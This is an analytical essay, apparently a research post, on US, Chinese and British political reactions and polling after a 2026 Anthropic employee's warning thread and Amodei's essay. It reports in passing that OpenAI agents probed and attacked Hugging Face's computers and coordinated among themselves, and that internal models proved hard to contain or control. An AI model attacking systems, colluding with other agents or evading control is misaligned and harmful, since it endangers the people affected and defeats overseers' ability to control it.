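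A lead of that size could support the opposite policy. A country that is a year ahead can slow down for a few months and still be in front. But it would lose its lead if it took the one or two extra years that Amodei hoped for, unless China slowed down as well.

Trump became much angrier after Amodei published his essay on 12 September. The next day he blamed unnamed negative forces for hyping dangers that would never materialise, according to *万斯称AI公司主动寻求监管像“特洛伊木马”，特朗普拒绝放缓AI发展* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). On 14 September he wrote three posts on Truth Social, reproduced in Edelson's *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions* (2026). He described a "sick conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China, and accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel". PBS News' *Trump pushes back as AI leaders fuel calls to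 rein in rapidly* (2026) also presented his remarks as a response to Amodei. Trump had dismissed Coxon only briefly, so Coxon contributed to the confrontation mainly by helping to start the argument that Amodei joined.

Trump argued that the government already had "tremendous criminal and regulatory powers" over AI companies, and that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail they needed. Existing law covers some of what happened in the summer, since breaking into another company's computers is a crime. But criminal law mostly works by punishing people afterwards, which is no help against a disaster that kills everyone.

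The president ended one post by warning "Conspiracy Theorists, Traitors, and Leakers" to beware. Coxon had revealed no secrets, but AI employees thinking of speaking publicly now had to consider the president's hostility as well as their employer's.

Vance made a more careful case on 14 September. He accepted that AI carried risks, but found it "a little bit weird" that so many leading companies were begging the government to regulate them and said it felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse". *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (IANS, 2026) noted that he named no company and did not explain what any of them hoped to gain. He wanted Congress and the White House to agree on rules that would address the risks and keep the country ahead of China. *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (Sunil, 2026) also quoted him as saying, "I don't think Americans should be scared of anything."

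His suspicion of the companies is reasonable, since regulatory capture does happen. But it doesn't apply to Coxon, who had left Anthropic and raised the possibility of a temporary ban on improving models, which no leading company had requested.

Vance's position was also an old one. Sunil recalled that in 2025 Vance had compared AI to the sword of the Marquis de Lafayette, which is dangerous in the wrong hands and an "incredible" tool for liberty in the right ones. A sword has no aims and cannot act on its own, so the comparison covers misuse by people but not the danger Coxon was describing, that nobody would be in control of AI.

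Other Republicans in Congress dismissed the warnings as a money grab on 23 September, even though they distrusted the largest AI companies, according to Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it': Republicans scoff at apocalyptic AI warnings* (2026). On 5 October Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" ahead of Anthropic's share offering, according to Stan's *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei* (2026).

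The right was divided, however. On 15 September, *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground* (Barrett, 2026) reported that Bannon, Trump's former adviser, agreed with Sanders that Washington was moving too slowly to control AI. Both men attended a conference on AI legislation in Washington that week. Their alliance predated the thread, since they had already joined in opposing data centres.

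### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders had been working on AI for most of the year. On 25 February he told the Senate that AI and robotics were part of the most profound technological revolution in history (Congressional Record, 2026). He and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez also proposed halting construction of data centres until Congress passed laws on AI (*Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*). In June he introduced a bill to tax the stock of the largest AI companies once and put the proceeds into a public fund.

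After the Hugging Face incident, Sanders (2026) wrote to Altman, Amodei and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on 10 August, asking them to pause AI development. He cited the July attack, similar incidents that Anthropic and Meta had reported, and news that AI had helped create new viruses. He also quoted the companies' earlier promises to stop if their models became too dangerous to handle. He warned that he and his Senate colleagues would act if the companies did not.

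Sanders and Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced their bill on 3 September. The press release from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, quotes messages that OpenAI's agents had sent one another, including "We should obey collective". Investigators had published their report on the agents eight days earlier. The release wrongly says the public learned in July that more than 1,000 agents were involved; at that point OpenAI had mentioned only two models. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

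The bill was therefore prompted largely by the Hugging Face incident, or at least its sponsors presented it that way, and Coxon had no part in its origins. When Sanders said on 9 September that he would "soon" introduce legislation, he was repeating a plan from six days earlier. Readers who first learned of the plan from a story about Coxon's resignation could easily have assumed that the resignation had prompted it.

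The sponsors released the full proposal on 23 September. In their summary, Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set out these main provisions:

- nobody may develop or deploy superintelligence;
- work on advanced AI must pause until a new federal agency has written safety rules and a process for reviewing models;
- people who break the ban face up to 20 years in prison, and companies face a "corporate death penalty";
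- the United States must seek international agreements against superintelligence.

All four were already in the announcement of 3 September. The later version also banned systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These include the ability to help design biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, deceive humans and modify the system's own functions. The first announcement had mentioned "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands", so the sponsors may have lengthened the list after the thread or just described it more fully.

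The summary defines superintelligence broadly, as any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks" or could easily be modified to do so. Matching people is much easier than surpassing the best of them in nearly every field. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. If he was right, the bill could have banned a product already on sale. Reason (2026) made a similar objection in the headline *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*.

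The September cascade affected who supported the bill more clearly than it affected the bill's contents. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that several current employees of AI companies had endorsed it. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety systems at OpenAI, thought superintelligence might turn out very well or very badly, and objected to "playing such games" with it. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who stressed that he was speaking only for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. The July letter had asked only for the means to slow down, but these employees backed a criminal ban on something their employers were trying to build. They did so nine days after the president's warning to leakers.

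That was a change in what some employees would publicly endorse, though they may have held these views before September and had no such bill to support. Even some AI safety advocates had reservations. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said the sponsors deserved credit but that "a more measured approach" was necessary. Cappelletti considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules, and it had not become law by early December.

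### Talks between the United States and China

The strongest practical objection to the bill was that China might carry on alone. Sanders replied that Ronald Reagan had negotiated with the Soviet Union over nuclear weapons and that Trump could likewise negotiate with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. In the week of the thread, the European Commission also called for global rules, ahead of Xi's visit to Washington later that month.

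AI was on the agenda for that visit before Coxon resigned. On 2 September, Steinhauser had published an article urging Trump and Xi to reach an "enforceable, verifiable" deal. The thread may have raised expectations, and Representative Ro Khanna said on 23 September that the United States urgently needed an agreement with China on inspections and safety standards. After the summit, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

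The dialogue was less closely related to Coxon's concerns than its name suggests. On 22 September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word artificial "makes it sound fake". When American officials said "superintelligence" after that, they often just meant AI. Trump also used the speech to condemn what he called a "globalist scheme to control" the technology.

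A channel for reporting incidents could still be useful. If a swarm of American AI agents broke into Chinese computers, both governments would want a quick way to establish that nobody had ordered an attack. But the channel would help only after something had gone wrong, and it did not limit how quickly either country could build more capable models.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while in the Chinese account the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". This was a change for Trump, who had said in September that a strong president was guardrail enough. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice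 of America (2026) noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

The agreement Bessent described has a precedent. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Extending that principle to other military decisions would be a substantial step if the two governments put it in writing and found a way to verify compliance. But it would not affect the civilian AI race, in which both companies Coxon accused were competing.

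Later that month *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The essay warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI at a runaway pace, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

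The remark about escaping constraints fits the summer's incidents better than it fits the thread, which was mostly about what AI developers believe. The essay could reflect worry among Chinese leaders, preparation for negotiations, or both. It is good evidence that the Party now permits such language in an important publication, but it doesn't commit China to anything. Publishing an essay about out-of-control models also carried little political risk in a year when the best-known examples were American.

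### Elections and action by the states

Democrats attacked Trump's resistance to regulation in the midterm elections, according to The Washington Post as retold by Phoenix. Edelson described fear of AI as a burning issue in the campaign. The Democrats won on 3 November, but it is hard to find evidence that fear of extinction contributed much to their victory. Voters had many other reasons for their choice, and data centres were the more familiar dispute about AI. Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) that investors were worried about what the Democrats' victory would mean for data centre construction.

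The result mattered more for what Congress might do next. Bills expire when a Congress ends, so Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce theirs after the new Congress meets in January 2027. Reason reported that Casar named a narrower measure, a ban on recursive self-improvement, as a priority in November. Coxon's minimum demand was that companies should not accelerate recursive self-improvement, so this ban is closer than the original bill to what Coxon had asked for. If the thread influenced any bill, it was most likely this one. However, Amodei had also urged caution about self-improvement, and a narrower ban was an obvious fallback for anyone whose wider ban had little chance of passing.

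State politicians moved faster. On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed an executive order to speed up a state law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies. Four days later, Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate AI. Cappelletti reported that possible 2028 presidential candidates, including Newsom and Moore, had rushed in recent weeks to show that they took the issue seriously.

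Newsom's order is the best example of a politician using legal power, not just words, soon after the thread. The timing suggests that the alarm of early September encouraged him, though the summer's incidents and his own ambitions could have done so too. Because the underlying law already existed, the order changed the timing of California's action more than its requirements. It did not address banning superintelligence or pausing its development.

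### Burnham's proposal and Sanders's December speech

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office published the call as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. Burnham wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

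Coxon had given a similar warning about self-improvement, but so had Amodei and the employees who signed the July letter, and by late November the prime minister could have heard it from any of them. Burnham's call carried more weight than a single MP's suggestion in September, because he will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI and the G20 presidency gives Britain some say over what the other members discuss.

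It still left British law unchanged. A parliamentary committee had called in September for a bill on AI, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That order is attractive to a country that hosts few of the leading developers, since its own rules would not bind a company training a model in California. But domestic rules may then have to wait for other governments to agree, including one whose president had denounced global control of AI two months earlier. China and Britain were both now saying that humans must keep control, which almost nobody would dispute. It will be harder to decide what counts as control and what a company must do when it can't show that it has it.

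In early December Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency" and again demanded a pause and a ban. His demands had hardly changed since 3 September. A senator cannot declare a national emergency, though Newsweek's headline, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026), makes the speech sound like an official act. The president can declare one, but Trump had said in September that he had no concerns about extinction.

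## Whether opinion changed or people only spoke up

Americans already thought poorly of AI before Coxon posted his thread, and the closest before-and-after comparisons show little change by the end of September. Those comparisons are about AI's effects in general, so fear of extinction could have grown without affecting them much. National polls also can't show separately what employees of AI companies think, and the preference cascade claim fits those employees best. The main evidence about them after September is an Axios report from late November, which suggests that many had developed new worries rather than admitted to old ones.

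### Polls from before and after the thread

Quinnipiac University asks Americans whether AI will do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. In March 2026, 55 per cent expected more harm, up 11 points in a year, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). By 30 September, after the Hugging Face incident, the thread and Amodei's essay, the figure was 53 per cent, which Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described as "little changed". The large shift on this question therefore came well before Coxon resigned. But the question could easily miss a new fear of extinction, because someone can fear that a future AI will kill everyone and still find today's chatbots useful.

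Reuters/Ipsos polls allow a comparison over a much shorter period. Lange (2026), in *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, reported that 39 per cent of 1,277 adults thought AI was having a negative impact on society in a four-day poll that ended on 20 September, up from 36 per cent in August and the highest figure since the pollsters began asking the question in March.

A rise of 3 points is too small to distinguish from chance. If August's poll had the same 3-point margin of error as September's, the margin on the difference between them is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points. The true change could be anything from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 7. Half the respondents called AI's impact neither negative nor positive, which means many people had no firm opinion to change.

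YouGov may have detected a faster change. Its *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports an Economist poll from 18–21 September in which 53 per cent of Democrats, 45 per cent of independents and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared in a week of prominent warnings. Neither headline gives a date for the increase, which could have begun months before the thread. In December 2025, 75 per cent of 1,287 British adults told YouGov they were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity. That did not leave many Britons to become newly concerned, though those who were only somewhat concerned could still become very concerned.

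Comparing one pollster's figures with another's is risky because pollsters recruit respondents differently and offer them different answers to choose from. In a YouGov (2026) survey that ended on 1 March, 43 per cent of respondents said AI had had a negative effect on society. In September's Reuters/Ipsos poll, which asked nearly the same question, the figure was 39 per cent. That difference may not mean that AI became slightly more popular over the summer.

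Opinion had also soured earlier in the year, in both the United States and Australia. In the survey Gallup (2026) ran with Bentley University, Americans' attitudes towards AI worsened after two years of improvement, most of all among young adults. The Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 64 per cent of Australians thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, up from 52 per cent in 2024. Coxon's thread cannot have caused either change, because both surveys came before it.

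### What people thought about extinction

Three months before the thread, 27 per cent of American voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two top issues. Jain (2026) reported these figures in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, from a survey of 3,008 registered voters for The Argument, a magazine, between 29 May and 3 June. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two. They made up more than nine in ten of those who expected extinction.

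These voters told a pollster what they thought, so they don't seem to have been hiding anything. They may have seen nothing they could do about AI, or may not have meant the answer very seriously. If the thread changed them, it probably made a belief they already held feel more urgent. Repeating the question about top issues in the autumn would be a good way to check, because a sharp rise from 6 per cent would show a change that may not appear in answers about belief.

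Politico's poll was the first large one about extinction after the thread. The London firm Public First questioned 2,064 adults online from 13 to 15 September, according to Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Seventeen per cent thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 per cent called the risk significant and 26 per cent called it moderate. Landymore (2026) reported in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that another 22 per cent saw little or no risk. That headline goes too far, since a person can call a risk moderate without being terrified.

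The comparison with Jain's 27 per cent depends on which answers count as "likely". The share rose by 10 points to 37 per cent if "almost certain" and "significant" both count, but fell by 10 points to 17 per cent if only "almost certain" does. The polls also sampled different groups, one registered voters and the other all adults.

If the 17 per cent meant their answer literally, they were far more pessimistic than Coxon or Hubinger, who both put the risk at around one in ten over ten years. But some may have meant that AI would almost certainly become capable of destroying humanity, not that it would do so. Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. It found that 38 per cent were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned, but someone who thinks the chance is 1 per cent might reasonably give either answer.

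YouGov's polling allows a longer comparison. In 2023, 18 per cent of respondents were very concerned that AI would end the human race and 28 per cent were somewhat concerned. AI ranked fifth among the nine possible causes of extinction in the survey. Since then, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share who were concerned has risen from 42 to 61 per cent among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45 to 44 per cent.

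Many events over three years could have caused this split, including Trump's support for rapid AI development. But the split is hard to reconcile with the simple explanation that the evidence persuaded everyone, because conservatives had access to the same news about rogue agents and showed no net change. The political gap was smaller in Politico's poll, where 70 per cent of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60 per cent of those who had voted for Trump were worried about at least a moderate risk of destruction.

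Politico's pollsters also asked whether AI leaders mean their warnings, which is close to Coxon's main claim. About half the respondents thought leaders who warned of extinction genuinely believed it, while 26 per cent thought the warnings were marketing. Later that month, 74 per cent told Quinnipiac they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The two results are compatible, since a reader who accepted Coxon's account would think AI leaders were sincere about the danger and reckless to carry on. Without an earlier poll on the same question, though, nobody can tell how many people he persuaded.

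Public worry was also broader than Coxon's. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52 per cent of respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September survey by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, in which about eight in ten adults thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), a truck driver in Minnesota said his greatest concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He could be among the 64 per cent who thought AI was developing too fast even if he has never thought about extinction.

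### Support for slowing down or stopping

Most Americans may already have supported a pause when Coxon resigned. Common Dreams reported that the progressive polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Sixty-eight per cent supported the bill and 25 per cent opposed it. Among Republicans, 63 per cent supported it. The firm released the results on 9 September, less than a day after the thread appeared, so it almost certainly did most or all of the interviews before the thread.

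Later polls found lower support for stopping, but they asked about different things:

| Poll | Date | What respondents supported | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress | Released 9 September | A temporary pause and a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% | Common Dreams |
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September | A pause because AI is already "good enough" | 48% | Anadolu Agency |
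| Reuters/Ipsos | 17–20 September | Slowing AI development | 55% | Lange |
| Quinnipiac | Released 30 September | Stopping powerful AI until companies' systems can be evaluated for safety | 30% | Quinnipiac University Poll |

The polls' different wording explains the apparent collapse in support for a pause much better than the thread does. Data for Progress asked people to support or oppose a bill. Quinnipiac offered four choices, and 47 per cent preferred to slow development down while 30 per cent wanted to stop it, so 77 per cent favoured some restraint. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise reported on 18 September that Americans wanted AI development slowed but not stopped.

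Support also depends on what people think they would give up. Quinnipiac found 86 per cent in favour of making companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. When it asked people to choose between safety and staying at the forefront of innovation, 81 per cent chose safety and 14 per cent innovation, as International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reported. When Reuters/Ipsos asked people to choose between safety and staying ahead of the rest of the world, 73 per cent chose safety and 23 per cent the lead. None of these questions asked people to consider losing a cure for a disease or China taking the lead, the costs that Amodei and Trump emphasise.

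Politicians may have underestimated how much restraint on AI voters would accept, which matters for the preference cascade claim. A senator who privately worried about AI could have kept quiet because the subject sounded eccentric, then discovered in September that most voters agreed. Lichtenberg warned that a cascade can make people appear to agree more than they do, but the agreement on slowing AI down seems to have been real and to have existed before the thread.

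### How long people paid attention

The Reuters/Ipsos poll that Lange reported comes closest to measuring how many Americans noticed the September warnings. In it, 69 per cent said they had kept up with reports of leading AI companies asking for slower development and more oversight. That description fits Amodei's essay better than Coxon's thread, since Coxon had just left his company and was criticising it. Someone who had seen Amodei on television but never heard of Coxon could honestly say yes, as could someone who had only glanced at a headline.

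The opening post's view count had almost stopped growing by the fifth day, but The Stanford Review was still investigating Coxon's resignation at the end of October. Although Mowshowitz had been among the first to describe the thread as part of a cascade, he did not mention Coxon in the introduction to his weekly newsletter on 26 November. The introduction mentioned a stock market fall, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, several new models and an argument over whether Anthropic planned to hand power to AI.

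One newsletter is poor evidence about the public. Google Trends, which shows how often people search for a term relative to its peak, would be better, especially with separate figures for Coxon's name and for AI and extinction. If searches for his name collapsed while the others stayed high, people had lost interest in him but not in the subject. News stories could be counted in the same way, though the midterm elections would have pushed many other subjects off the front page in late October whatever readers thought of them.

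### Two changes of mind in November

*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, 24 November 2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others thought training should stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

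The words "no longer" imply that these employees had changed their minds, and the tests gave them a reason. If so, they were persuaded mostly by new evidence, which Coxon couldn't have described in September if the tests came later. Employees who had worried all along may have found such results easier to discuss because colleagues had already spoken publicly. But the employees who spoke to Axios didn't put their names to their fears as Hubinger and Marks had in September. They may have wanted to protect confidential test results or still feared their employers. Either way, the report is a weak example of people gaining the courage to speak openly.

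The report's subject is also narrower than Coxon's. A model can be too dangerous to release because criminals would misuse it or because it evades control, even if it wouldn't kill everyone. "Many" could mean a few dozen people or half the staff. The companies' replies did little to contradict the report. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and pointed out that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. That is a serious objection to withholding models, since the Hugging Face attack involved an unreleased model.

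The other change of mind was more explicit. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster known for long interviews with AI researchers, wrote on 13 November in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. One of his main reasons was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics.

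Patel's announcement doesn't fit a preference cascade well. He said his forecast had changed, not that he had been hiding it, and as an independent podcaster he had no employer to offend. He could have absorbed other people's alarm, since he talks to researchers for a living and interviewed Paul Christiano that same month. But the reason he gave, AI's progress in mathematics, was one anyone could check. Coxon had also cited mathematics to explain his worry, so both men may have been reacting to the same progress.

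Patel's reasoning depends on whether AI research resembles mathematics. A computer can check a formal proof, which gives an AI system clear feedback on each attempt. In AI research, testing a promising idea may require a long and expensive experiment, which could slow progress even if the system has excellent ideas. But many research tasks involve code or small experiments that give quick answers. Patel could also be right about when AI will surpass people without Coxon being right about the danger, because his forecast doesn't cover what AI will do afterwards.

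Not everyone in the industry had become more worried. In the same November newsletter, Mowshowitz listed Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, among the people worried about AI killing everyone, and "some lab employees" among the less worried. Any new pressure to sound frightened had therefore not silenced every sceptical employee.

### Why the causes are hard to separate

The Hugging Face reports, Coxon's thread, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result and Amodei's essay came out between 26 August and 12 September. Politico's pollsters began work the day after the essay, so their respondents could have been reacting to any of these. Quinnipiac introduced its results as following "recent warnings about rogue AI agents", a phrase that rules out few of these events. The Anadolu story about Politico's poll also carried a link to fresh news that OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face for weaknesses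 two months before the main attack.

Even if the 3-point rise in the Reuters/Ipsos series was real, the published totals don't show what caused it. Coxon's thread might have caused all of it. Or the thread might have had no effect, while the Hugging Face reports added 5 points and Trump's attacks on those demanding restrictions removed 2.

There may be no correct way to divide the credit. If Coxon's thread alarmed people only because they had just read about rogue agents, taking away either the thread or the incident would have removed the whole effect, so it makes no sense to say that one caused 60 per cent of the alarm and the other 40. The events may also have influenced one another. Amodei wrote that he had become convinced over several months, and he may already have been writing the long essay he published four days after the thread. But if the thread made him publish sooner or write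 more bluntly, Coxon was indirectly responsible for some of the essay's influence.

Weekly polls could help a little. The Economist/YouGov polls of 28–31 August and 18–21 September both ran from Friday to Monday. If the schedule held in between, one poll ended on 7 September, the day before the thread, and the next began on 11 September, the day before Amodei's essay. People who answered that Friday could have seen Coxon's warning but not Amodei's. Comparing them with the previous week's respondents would come close to isolating the thread's effect, if both polls included the same question about AI. But one day's sample would be small, and people who answer on the first day of a poll may differ from those who answer later.

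A pollster could separate the causes better with an experiment that randomly assigned people to read the thread, Amodei's essay, an account of the Hugging Face incident or an unrelated article, then asked them all the same questions about extinction. Random assignment would make the groups alike on average, so differences in their answers would come from what they had read. But by December many people had already heard some of this news, and reading a thread for a survey is different from hearing about it all week from friends and television presenters.

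Beliefs that employees won't state openly are harder to measure. Social scientists sometimes use a list experiment for this. Half the staff would see four harmless statements and report only how many they agreed with. The other half would see the same four plus a fifth, such as "AI has at least a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone". If the averages were 1.8 and 2.2, the difference of 0.4 would mean that about 40 per cent agreed with the fifth statement, although nobody had to reveal their own answer. If only 15 per cent would say so under their own names, roughly 25 per cent of the staff would be keeping that belief to themselves.

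Old messages might show what employees believed in June, which a list experiment run now could not. Coxon described people at Anthropic debating the risks openly among themselves, and the company's Slack archive presumably contains dated examples from before the Hugging Face incident. Independent researchers could compare what the same people wrote there in the spring with what they said publicly in September, much as Kuran used confidential surveys from before the East German revolution. However, Anthropic is preparing to sell shares, which gives it good reasons to refuse them access.
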